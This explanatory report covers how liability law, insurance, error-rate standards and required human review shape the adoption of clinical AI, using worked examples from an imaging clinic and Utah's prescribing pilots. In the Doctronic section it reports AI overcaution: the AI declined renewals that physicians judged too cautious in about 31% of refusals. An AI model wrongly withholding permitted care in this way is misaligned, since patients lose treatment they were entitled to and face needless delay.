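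Under full liability the clinic prefers tool B by $3 a scan, the same margin as under an outcome-based payment of $1,000 an error. But at a fee of $40 it loses money on every option, so the payer has to raise the fee to at least $42 or the clinic will stop reading scans. For the extra $2, patients are fully compensated for harm that they used to bear themselves, which averaged $20 a scan.

If patients are compensated for only half of the harm, the clinic goes back to tool A. As under capitation, it prefers tool B only when it bears more than 85% of the harm, and malpractice law makes it bear far less. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined about 30,000 hospital records from New York in 1984, estimated that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. If the clinic bore only 2% of the harm, it would earn $24.40 a scan with tool A and $7.80 with tool B. Courts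 could make up for missing claims by awarding more than the harm, but with 2% of patients claiming, they would have to award 50 times the harm.

In the last row, the clinic keeps a human reader who makes twice as many errors as tool B, and no increase in the fee would change that. A legal system could unintentionally produce this result by holding software to a stricter rule than people.

### Negligence and strict liability

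Under negligence, someone who causes harm pays only if they took less care than a reasonable person would have in their position. Under strict liability, they pay no matter how careful they were. The table above assumes strict liability.

If a court applied negligence and decided that a reasonable clinic would use tool B, the clinic would pay for every error with the human reader or tool A and for none with tool B. Its margin would be –$10 with the human reader, –$5 with tool A and $8 with tool B. The fee could stay at $40, but patients whose scans tool B misread would get no compensation. The clinic would choose tool B as long as it expected to pay for more than 57% of the harm from tool A, compared with 85% under strict liability, where it would also pay for tool B's errors.

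If the court instead treated the human reader's 2% error rate as reasonable, the clinic would earn $10 with the human, $8 with tool B and –$5 with tool A, and would keep the human. A negligence rule therefore works only if the court sets the right standard. Malpractice cases also tend to concern whether a doctor handled one scan reasonably, and seldom whether the clinic should have bought a different tool.

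American courts adopted strict liability for defective products in the middle of the twentieth century because injured people had trouble proving what a manufacturer had done wrong. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the rule has since drifted back towards negligence for design defects, where the injured person must usually show that a reasonable alternative design existed. A patient harmed by tool A could point to tool B, which costs $17 more per scan and prevents $20 of harm. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that liability without proof of fault remains a workable option for AI.

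### Who can prevent which errors

So far the clinic has paid for everything, but it controls only some of the causes of an error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes its liability rule from the economist Steven Shavell, who held that whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply should be liable. When several parties can each reduce the harm, any party that isn't liable will do too little to prevent it.

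Suppose tool A's three errors per 100 scans have different causes. The developer could prevent one with better training data, at a cost of $6 a scan. The clinic could prevent another by adjusting its scanner to suit the tool, for $3 a scan. A clinician could catch the third by reviewing every result, for $12 a scan. Averaged over 100 scans, each error does $10 of harm per scan, so the developer and the clinic should prevent theirs, but the clinician's review would cost more than the harm it prevents. Suppose also that the clinic cannot tell how accurate the tool is, and so won't pay the developer extra for a better one.

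| Who pays for the errors | Who acts | Errors left per 100 scans | Prevention plus harm, per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician who signs | Nobody | 3 | $30 |
| Developer | Developer | 2 | $26 |
| Clinic | Clinic | 2 | $23 |
| Clinic and developer, half each | Clinic | 2 | $23 |
| Clinic if it was careless, otherwise developer | Both | 1 | $19 |

An even split fails because the developer would spend $6 to save $5. The last rule works because each side faces the full cost of its own carelessness. The clinic adjusts its scanner to avoid being found negligent, and the developer improves the tool because it pays for any remaining harm. *Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions* (Chopard and Musy, 2025) compares mixed regimes like this with ones that treat users and manufacturers alike.

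The division of liability would matter much less if the clinic could see the error rate. A liable clinic would pay up to $10 more for the improved tool, and the developer would make it. The law can also give the clinic that information indirectly, by making developers pay for all of their tools' errors. If developers passed that cost on, tool A would cost the clinic $45 a scan and tool B $42, so the clinic could find the better tool by comparing prices, even if it knew neither error rate.

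Passing the cost on has drawbacks for safety, though. In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), liability gives the developer of an underlying AI model a direct reason to want more safety, but it also reduces everyone's profits, which leaves less money for safety. Which effect is larger depends on the assumptions about accident costs. In one case, liability changes only the fee that the developer charges.

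According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Colorado's 2026 replacement for its AI Act divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. It applies to discrimination claims over important decisions that automated tools materially influenced, so it wouldn't cover an ordinary misread scan.

### Contracts and the person who signs

Developers and adopters can shift liability by contract before anyone is hurt. A developer may ask the buyer for an indemnity, a promise to cover the developer's losses if a patient sues. If the law made tool A's developer pay for its errors but the clinic had signed such a clause, the clinic would end up paying and would again have to judge the tool itself. According to Medical Economics (2025), contracts can shift liability long before a case reaches court, and hospitals also face claims if they fail to vet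 and monitor their tools.

A licence can protect the developer more directly. Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Developers can also argue that federal authorisation of a device blocks some claims. A Louisiana court considered this question in 2024 in a case against the device maker Dexcom.

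Under such a licence, the clinician is the last person to make a decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the same problem with AI agents, where the supervisor who approves the final step is exposed to blame and the designer of the faulty component is not. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* expected to be at fault if a patient died after a machine's bad advice, because "the doctor is still supposed to be overseeing it."

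Signing off sometimes catches errors, and then it makes sense to hold the person who signs off responsible for doing it badly. In the table above, though, the clinician could catch only one error in three, and catching it would cost more than it was worth, so making her pay for all three would prevent none of them.

### Europe's new rule for software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It replaces a directive from 1985 and settles a long-running dispute by counting software, including AI, as a product. The developer of a defective AI system must compensate people for death, injury, damage to property and some loss of data, even if it was not careless.

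Patients still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them. Because this is hard with AI, courts can order a developer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient's account is likely to be true. Developers remain responsible for defects that their updates introduce, so the one that secretly swapped a cheaper model into tool B could not avoid liability by arguing that the original version was sound. Developers also cannot exclude their liability to patients by contract.

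Even so, the directive would do little to affect the choice between tools A and B. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, but not merely because a better one is on sale. If tool A's developer openly advertised a 3% error rate, a patient harmed by one of those errors might have no claim.

The directive also covers only products. The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have made it easier to sue anyone whose fault led to a harmful AI output, including a clinic, by letting courts presume that the fault caused the output. The European Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against clinics therefore depend on each country's own law, which for medical care mostly means negligence. The rule for misreadings by defective software will be stricter than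 the rule for misreadings by radiologists, which moves Europe some way towards the last row of the clinic's first table.

### American malpractice law and what jurors think

In the United States, a patient who sues for malpractice must show that the doctor owed them a duty of care and injured them by breaching it. Courts usually judge a breach by the standard of care, which is what competent doctors would do in the same situation. Little case law deals with AI specifically. Guha and Mello, of Stanford, reviewed 803 court cases and drew on 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, some of them outside health care.

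Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, applied this test to a doctor who gets advice from AI. Suppose the software recommends an unusual dose of a cancer drug. If the doctor follows the advice and the patient is harmed, she has departed from standard care and may be liable. If she gives the usual dose and the patient does badly, she has followed standard care. The legally safest way for her to use AI is therefore to confirm what she would have done anyway, which wastes most of the benefit of a tool that is better than standard care. According to HealthExec, they expected this to change in time, with reliance on AI becoming a defence well before rejecting its advice became a ground for liability.

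For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave about 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a cancer case in March 2020. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the patient was harmed. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. For *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with Americans, Germans and German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

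| What the AI advised and what the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Doctors who rejected the unusual dose didn't score clearly better in any group than those who accepted it, and in 2020 they scored slightly worse. This suggests that standard care was not the safe choice. Among Americans, the penalty for rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71 between the two surveys, so jurors' deference to AI may not be growing as its use spreads.

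These are opinions about one made-up case, given as ratings rather than verdicts and without lawyers or expert witnesses. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on a more recent mock-trial experiment, published in *NEJM AI*, that asked for verdicts on radiologists who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case, more than when AI had missed it too. Fewer ruled against the radiologist if they were told how often the AI was wrong.

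So Price and colleagues were probably right about the doctrine but too pessimistic about juries. The practical danger is instead that doctors will go along with bad AI tools because that is legally safer than overruling them. Suppose the imaging clinic's tool flags a scan, the radiologist thinks there is a 2% chance that it is right, and a follow-up scan costs $200. A miss would cost the patient $1,000, so the follow-up prevents $20 of expected harm and isn't worth doing. But the payer covers the $200 and the radiologist would face the lawsuit, so she orders it. Michael Bernstein, who led the mock-trial research, worries about this kind of defensive medicine.

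### Whether liability changes how clinicians use AI

Clinicians say they worry about liability. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome from AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* pooled four surveys, in which 132 of 275 respondents raised concerns about accountability for missed diagnoses. The share ranged from 12% to 85% across the surveys, too wide a range for the pooled figure to mean much.

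Li, Navathe and Zhang (2025) argue in *Aligning incentives* that if an AI tool warns an obstetrician that a patient is at risk of depression and the clinic has nowhere to send her, the doctor may see the alert mainly as a source of legal risk. They suggest building referrals into the tool, having case managers handle them, and making the rules clearer.

The risk of lawsuits has not stopped doctors from using AI. In the AMA's 2026 survey, more than 80% used it professionally, up from 38% in 2023 (Pennic, 2026, *AMA Survey*). Adoption figures can't show whether fear of lawsuits steers doctors towards safer uses, such as writing notes, and away from diagnosis.

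*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) models the effect of the legal risk created by a 2024 federal rule that bars federally funded providers from discriminating through clinical algorithms. In the model, a doctor who follows a tool that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group is liable when the tool errs on a patient from that group.

Suppose the right treatment is worth $1,000 to a patient. The doctor is 80% sure of it without help, and the tool is right 90% of the time for similar patients, so following the tool gains the patient $100 on average. If the doctor must pay $1,500 whenever she follows the tool and it is wrong, following it costs her $150 on average. A doctor who counts her own money and the patient's benefit equally therefore ignores the tool. If the developer raises its accuracy to 95%, the patient's average gain rises to $150 and the doctor's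 average cost falls to $75, so she uses it.

Luan and colleagues find that this pattern holds generally in their model. As liability rises, doctors at first use AI less for disadvantaged patients. Past some point, the developer invests enough in accuracy for these patients that doctors use AI more for them again. A moderate penalty can therefore do more harm than either no penalty or a large one. Requiring equal accuracy can leave both groups worse off, because the developer may meet the requirement largely by making the tool less accurate for other patients. The model leaves out malpractice. Federal agencies now have orders to give this kind of enforcement low priority.

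Ordinary medicine provides better evidence that liability rules change care. In a 2008 study of American births, the economists Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod compared states that changed their malpractice laws with states that didn't. Doctors performed more procedures and mothers had more complications in states that capped damages for pain and suffering. Procedures and complications both fell in states that stopped making one defendant pay for another's share of the fault.

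### The campaign for a shield

In autumn 2026 the AMA published a brief on who it thinks should pay when clinical AI harms patients. It gave separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI, and argued that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm when much of AI's development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The AMA also criticised vendors' indemnity clauses, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

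In November, the AMA called for state and federal shield laws to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended. Where an employer or insurer requires a particular tool, the AMA wants the hospital, insurer or vendor to be liable for the tool's errors. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. Hospitals generally want developers to be responsible for monitoring how the systems perform, because hospitals find it hard to spot flaws in opaque systems. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes post-sale monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk.

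The effect of a shield depends on where the liability goes. If it moves to the developer, prices can lead the clinic to choose tool B, as in the $45 and $42 example. If it moves to the developer but a licence shifts it back to the doctor, who is now immune, nobody pays for errors and the clinic goes back to tool A. A shield that also covered the clinic, as the doctor's employer, would have the same result unless patients could sue the developer successfully. The AMA's disclosure proposal might do more for quality than the shield, because a clinic that knew the error rates could be blamed for ignoring them.

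"Used as intended" also needs a definition, because a doctor who approves 300 results an hour with little checking may be using the tool as its developer expects. Bernstein and his colleagues found that double-checking AI's results could lower a doctor's legal risk, but double-checking takes up the time that AI was supposed to save.

*Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) analyses who should pay when an AI acts as the doctor and a patient is harmed. If an AI adjusts a patient's blood-pressure medicine and the patient has a stroke, the cause could be a bad dose, missed pills or the disease itself. When the medical record can separate these causes, making the AI's owner pay for the AI's errors gives the right incentive. When it can't, a payment large enough to deter those errors also insures patients against the results of not taking their pills. The best rule may be strict liability,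 negligence, a safe harbour (protection for anyone who follows set procedures) or no liability at all, depending on the record. Chan adds that developers design the software that writes the record, and can do so with future lawsuits in mind.

### Insurance

Clinics and developers usually insure against large claims, and how the insurer sets premiums determines how much of the incentive to avoid errors remains. If the insurer knows each tool's error rate, it charges $30 a scan for tool A and $10 for tool B, and the clinic chooses tool B as it would under full liability. If the insurer charges everyone $20, the clinic earns $5 with tool A and loses $12 with tool B, so it chooses tool A. American malpractice premiums are closer to this flat charge because they depend mainly on a doctor's specialty and location.

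Without insurance, a small developer can escape most of the cost of its errors by going bankrupt. Suppose tool A reads a million scans a year and does $30 million of harm, but its developer has only $5 million. The developer can pay at most $167 per error, far below the $850 at which tool B becomes the better choice. The AMA's proposal for compulsory insurance would deal with this if the required cover were large enough.

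Insurers could also act as regulators by inspecting tools or refusing to cover bad ones. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines this for developers of the most advanced AI and points out that insurers can regulate only harms for which somebody is liable. If a licence leaves the doctor responsible for every decision, the developer's insurer has little reason to care how accurate the tool is. The article argues that no-fault liability generally complements regulation by insurers.

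No-fault compensation goes further by paying injured patients regardless of who was to blame. Sie discusses it in *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation* alongside proposals to hold whole supply chains strictly liable, which he thinks stretch tort law's principles too far. A fund could compensate many of the patients who never sue. But if the fund charged the same $20 for every scan, the clinic would again earn $17 more with tool A than with tool B. To change that, the fund would have to set the charge for each tool according to its errors, estimated from the claims.

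## Setting standards for results or requiring human review

Regulators can forbid a bad tool outright, whatever the payer's fee and whoever would have paid for the errors. Their rule can set a standard for results, such as allowing at most 2% of scan readings to be wrong, or it can tell the clinic how to work, most often by requiring human review. A rule on results lets the clinic find the cheapest way to meet it, but somebody has to measure the errors. Inspectors can check compliance with a rule on method by looking at the clinic's procedures, but a clinic can follow the required procedure and still misread the scan.

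### A limit on errors at the imaging clinic

The table gives the clinic's margin per scan at a $40 fee under different rules. In the last row, a clinician quickly checks every AI reading, which costs $8 and catches one error in five.

| Rule | Human reader | Tool A | Tool B | What the clinic uses | Errors per 1,000 scans | Total cost to society per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | $25 | $8 | Tool A | 30 | $45 |
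| At most 2% errors | $10 | Barred | $8 | Human reader | 20 | $50 |
| At most 2% errors, plus $5 for AI that passes | $10 | Barred | $13 | Tool B | 10 | $42 |
| Review of every AI reading | $10 | $17 | $0 | Tool A with review | 24 | $47 |

The 2% limit protects patients from tool A, but the clinic then keeps its human reader because it makes $2 more per scan that way than it would with tool B. Society as a whole is worse off than with no rule.

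Adding $5 for AI tools that meet the limit makes tool B the most profitable choice, which the add-on could not do without the limit. If the payer also lowers the base fee to $35, tool B earns the clinic $8, the human reader earns it $5, and the payer still spends $40 on each scan.

A minimum standard gives no one a reason to exceed it. Suppose tool A's developer spends another $5 a scan to lower its error rate to exactly the 2% limit. The clinic would earn $25 with the improved tool, including the add-on, and would drop tool B. The regulator could tighten the limit to 1%, but that would also bar human readers, and a clinic that couldn't get tool B would have to stop reading scans.

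Under the review requirement, the clinic still buys tool A. The check costs $8 a scan. It prevents $6 of harm with tool A but only $2 with tool B, where it also eliminates the clinic's margin. Requiring the same check for every tool therefore burdens the accurate tool most, because it has the fewest errors to catch.

### "Better than today"

CMS chose a standard for results in its November 2026 clinical AI roadmap, which, according to Bettelheim, calls for AI to be "better than today" in safety and effectiveness. CMS would start with lower-risk uses and allow more autonomy if the evidence supports it, without requiring anyone to adopt AI. It wants national standards so that developers don't face different rules in each state. It also proposes to pay for results, partly by extending ACCESS to primary care. CMS acknowledges that AI can invent facts and carry bias, but wants to weigh those risks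 against the delays and avoidable errors of ordinary care. Analysts at Bourne Partners expect any increase in autonomy to depend on staged deployment, human oversight and continued monitoring.

Whether tool A passes depends on what counts as "today". The imaging clinic's existing patients have a human reader who gets 2% of scans wrong, so tool A fails for them. It passes easily for people nearby who get no scan, because they currently have no reading at all. A regulator could approve tool A only for people who have no other access to scans, but the clinic would then earn $15 more on every existing patient it moved into that group.

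The standard also requires knowing how good today's care is, and clinics seldom measure their own readers' errors. Stephanie Carlton, CMS's deputy administrator and chief clinical AI officer, wants to collect only the data that show whether the technology works and does no harm. Fierce Healthcare's *At CTA event, federal officials outline AI ambitions as clinicians debate risks* reports that she said at an industry event in September that CMS didn't want to build "a whole quality industrial complex around reporting". Light reporting makes AI cheaper to adopt, but it makes it harder to notice when a tool is slightly worse than the person it replaced.

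The FDA is considering how to test generative AI before it reaches patients. In a discussion paper in August, it outlined an assessment based on how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It is also considering a two-step test of competence, which Carlton compared to medical training. Developers would first show the AI's abilities on extensive benchmarks, like earning a degree, and then confirm them with real patients, like completing a residency.

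British law on self-driving cars sets a higher standard than today's average performance. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Average driving includes drunk, tired and distracted people, so a car could be safer than average and still fall short of that standard. The principles must also aim to make the roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles. If the average radiologist misread 2% of scans and a careful one 1.5%, an AI tool with a 1.8% error rate would improve on today's average but fail a test modelled on the Act.

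In finance, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority applies a much broader rule on results. Since July 2023, its Consumer Duty has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Duty covers product design, price and value, whether customers understand the products, and the support they get afterwards. It doesn't set how many people a bank must employ on its helpline, but a bank that replaces the helpline with a chatbot must still monitor whether customers get the help they need, and its board must review the results at least once a year. If customers found it easy to open an account through the chatbot but nearly impossible to complain, the bank could be in breach even though the chatbot worked as designed.

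The Duty covers some aspects of quality that a purchasing contract can't specify, because the regulator doesn't have to list every way of cutting corners in advance. But a firm can't be sure beforehand which outcomes the regulator will accept as good, and customers can't sue for a breach of the Duty itself. A limit on error rates is far more predictable, but it covers only the errors that someone counts.

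### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing staged autonomy with real prescriptions. A 2024 law lets the state temporarily waive rules for companies that try out AI under supervision. In January 2026 the state allowed Doctronic, which offers an AI doctor, to use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The AI can't start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complicated cases to a physician.

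The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes three phases of human review for prescription renewals by Doctronic's AI, each looser than the last. In phase one, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, a clinician reviews each renewal soon after the AI issues it. In phase three, clinicians check random samples. Phase three resembles "supervised autonomy", the third of four levels in PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026). That report places most products now on sale at the lowest two levels.

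Accounts differ on when the checks loosen. In Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Mello, of Stanford, describes physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, then a random 10% sample. If the threshold counts all patients together, a drug category with few patients might get almost no advance checking.

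Doctronic's Utah pilot was still in phase one seven months after launch. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they wanted more information, a second physician usually thought it unnecessary, and at least one of the two physicians accepted 97% of the recommendations. In January, Doctronic had said its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time.

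The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and physicians thought 31% of those refusals were too cautious. Out of 100 requests, it wrongly held back about nine and recommended about two that neither physician accepted. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, said that the company could tune the system to approve more. That would save physicians' time and spare patients a delay, but it could also increase the number of bad renewals. The choice resembles the imaging clinic's, but is further complicated because the company's own physicians supplied the data. The state has begun an independent review.

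Agreement with a physician is also only a proxy for what matters, which is whether patients stay well. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported no robust evidence of benefit, because the state had scheduled most outcome measurements for later phases.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. State officials refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and later set up a joint working group with the board. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

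Officials also considered a rule on method, which would require Doctronic to have access to the patient's existing medical record. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared the benefits of access with the information that American clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription, so the baseline was again current practice rather than the best possible care.

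A second pilot goes further by letting AI write new prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes an acne service from Nolla Health that starts at $4.99 a month and chooses from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. Acne creams rarely cause serious harm, so a short first phase is easier to defend than it would be for heart medicine.

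### Laws that require a human decision

Utah's scheme lets a company earn its way out of full review, but California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, does not. It bars health insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity, and reserves those decisions for a physician or another qualified professional. Insurers may still use AI to help, provided it considers the patient's own history and they periodically review its performance.

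Requiring human review of insurance refusals makes sense because the insurer profits from wrongful ones. If software wrongly refuses a $2,000 treatment, the insurer keeps the $2,000, and the error may go undetected unless the patient appeals. A limit on the share of decisions overturned on appeal would miss wrongful refusals that patients didn't know how to appeal.

But a human decision costs too little to change the insurer's incentive. If the physician's review costs $40, refusing the treatment still saves $1,960. So SB 1120 protects patients only to the extent that physicians review cases properly and are free to disagree with the software. An insurer that judged its physicians by how many cases they closed per hour could meet the requirement for a human decision and still issue much the same refusals.

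European data protection law has a broader rule, which gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent. As in California, the rule applies however accurate the software becomes.

### Who gains from required reviews

Clinicians help to write the rules on AI, and many of them earn money from the reviews those rules require. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care*, by the economists Jonas Fooken, Ali Furkan Kalay and Metin Uyanik, models what follows from this. A provider's gain from AI in each case is

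s = B − θx

where B is what the provider saves when AI helps with tasks such as preparing images, x is the number of paid reviews lost because AI can do the whole job, and θ is the provider's margin on each review.

In their example, a review pays 1 and costs the provider 0.5, so θ is 0.5, and AI assistance can save at most 0.25 per case. For any report, AI can assist before it can do the report alone. The provider therefore gains 0.25 when AI starts to assist but ends up losing 0.25 once AI replaces the review.

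Reports vary in difficulty, so the change is gradual across many of them. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's formulas, compare the share of cases in which AI would be best for patients with the share that results when providers influence the decision.

| Reports AI can assist with | Reports AI can do alone | Provider's gain per case | Best share for patients | Share with provider influence |
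|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 2% | 0.03 | 42% | 43% |
| 50% | 16% | 0.05 | 45% | 48% |
| 84% | 50% | –0.04 | 48% | 46% |
| 98% | 84% | –0.18 | 52% | 40% |
| 100% | 100% | –0.25 | 63% | 46% |

Providers at first push AI use slightly beyond what is best for patients, but they begin to resist it once it can complete about 38% of reports alone. Adoption then falls even as the AI improves. It later recovers, but the gap between actual and ideal use keeps widening.

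The policymaker in the model cares about patients but will accept a dollar of harm to them if providers gain at least 75 cents. Under-adoption happens when providers can influence only where payers cover AI, while an independent body sets the number of reviews at the level best for patients. Providers can then recover their lost fees only by keeping AI out.

If providers can also influence the review requirement, they recover part of the income by getting more reviews than patients need. The excess is θ/(λc), where λ (here 0.75) is the weight the policymaker puts on patients and c (here 4) measures how quickly patients lose out as reviews move away from the best number. This gives one extra review for every six cases. Providers earn about 0.08 per case from the extra reviews, and patients lose about 0.06. The loss is smaller than the fee because some of the extra reviews still catch something.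 In return, providers tolerate AI in about 3% more of all cases.

In this example, patients do better when the independent body sets the reviews, even though fewer of them get AI. The result can reverse if hospitals keep all the savings. Physicians then gain nothing from the cases that AI handles alone, so they turn against it earlier, when it can do about 18% of reports. So many patients may then miss out on AI that it becomes worthwhile to require extra reviews to win the physicians' support.

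Paying providers a fixed amount per case makes them push for fewer required reviews instead of more. An extra review brings in no fee but still takes 0.5 of the physician's time, so θ becomes −0.5. A provider gains 0.75 per case when AI does everything alone, and the provider's influence pushes the requirement one review in six below the best number for patients. The imaging clinic, which receives $40 whoever reads the scan, would lobby against required reviews, but its radiologists would lobby for them if the clinic paid them for each reading.

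The model uses illustrative numbers rather than data, and Fooken and colleagues do not attribute motives to anyone. They note that in 2020 American radiology's professional bodies supported assistive AI but opposed systems that interpret scans without a physician's confirmation. The model could explain this position, but so could the reason the radiologists gave, that performance might vary from one site to another. A better test would compare physicians' positions in countries that pay them in different ways. In Denmark, for example, hospital physicians earn a salary and lose no fee when AI reads an X-ray.

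Older rules on supervising nurses give some indirect evidence about requiring human review. Studies cited in the paper found that prices fell and routine care increased when American states let nurse practitioners work more independently. Another study found no evidence of more inpatient deaths after states dropped the requirement for physicians to supervise nurse anaesthetists. But the nurses had years of training and a track record, and a new AI system may have neither.

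### When a review is worth its cost

The case for review is strongest when nobody yet knows how a tool performs. Reviewers protect the first patients, and their disagreements with the AI show where it goes wrong. A short trial can also miss serious errors. If physicians found none in Nolla's first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. If they still had found none after 250 patients, the upper limit would be about 1.2%, and after 1,250 it would be about 0.24%.

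For renewals of heart or diabetes drugs, 0.24% is still a lot. Suppose an AI makes one fatal mistake in every 100,000 renewals, and society values preventing a death at $10 million. The expected harm is $100 a renewal, so an $8 review would pay for itself if it caught more than 8% of those mistakes. But there is a 99% chance that no fatal mistake would occur in the first 1,250 patients, and reviewing a random 10% of later renewals would miss nine out of ten. A regulator that requires review only after finding such mistakes will therefore take a long time to act.

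It is less clear whether reviewers would catch them. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the AMA, told the September event about patients who come in for a refill with a new tremor, or something else that makes him think again. But the physicians in Utah's phase one judge the information the AI has collected, so they wouldn't see the tremor either. Utah separately requires a physician to evaluate patients at regular intervals, in person or by video, which is more likely to reveal it. A reviewer who has approved several hundred correct renewals in a row may also stop looking closely, and may still be blamed for missing an incorrect one.

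Laura Adams, of the National Academy of Medicine, argued at the same event that reviewing every decision can cause needless delay where AI has already performed well, as in some image analysis. She wants to find out when a clinician's involvement improves results and when it reduces the benefit of AI. Regulators could test this by comparing AI alone with AI plus review on the same cases. If the imaging clinic's $8 check prevents $2 of harm with tool B, the regulator should stop requiring it for that tool, but should keep requiring it for a tool with which it prevents $20 of harm.

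Review may also be worth paying for because patients trust it. Going without a scan costs a person $100 on average, while tool A costs society $45 a scan without review and $47 with it. If more than about 4 in 100 patients would skip the scan unless a clinician checked the result, requiring review would save more than it costs. But patients would have to believe that the clinician checks properly, and they have little reason to if the review misses four out of five errors.

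## Does AI adopted to save money lower quality in hospitals and firms?

The fees, penalties and rules described so far are worthwhile only if adopters who want to save money serve people worse. The imaging clinic does, because in that example tool A is both the cheapest and the least accurate option. Real adopters have more varied motives and sometimes better tools to choose from, and in a few cases researchers have measured the effects on the people they serve.

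### What adopters say they want

When the US government asked companies that used AI in 2016–18 why they had adopted it, more named quality than labour. The shares below come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Motivation for artificial intelligence technology adoption and utilization*, which covers about 141,000 companies. Many companies gave more than one reason.

| Reason for adopting AI | All industries | Manufacturers |
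|---|---|---|
| Improve the quality or reliability of processes | 49.4% | 54.8% |
| Upgrade outdated processes | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Automate tasks that staff performed | 27.6% | 38.3% |
| Expand the range of goods or services | 23.9% | 25.5% |

"Quality" here means the quality of the company's own processes, so a bank that wanted fewer typing errors in its records would have picked the same reason as a clinic that wanted better diagnoses. Managers may also be more comfortable answering "quality" than "replacing staff".

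Highfill and Samuels's *AI Expectations and Outcomes* tests whether companies' reasons for adopting AI predicted their industry's later output, inputs and productivity. According to TechInformed, the clearest link was that productivity later grew faster in industries where adopters wanted to offer new goods or services. Labour's contribution to growth did not fall significantly in industries where adopters wanted to automate labour. Industry totals are an imprecise measure of AI's effects, though, because most companies in each industry weren't using it yet.

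*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer survey, from the end of 2025, of nearly 750 finance chiefs and other executives. Gains in revenue per worker were most consistently associated with adopting AI to improve products or reach customers better, and less with adopting it only to cut costs. This is modest evidence that pursuing quality pays, but revenue per worker can also rise because a company charges more, and the same executives reported both the motive and the result.

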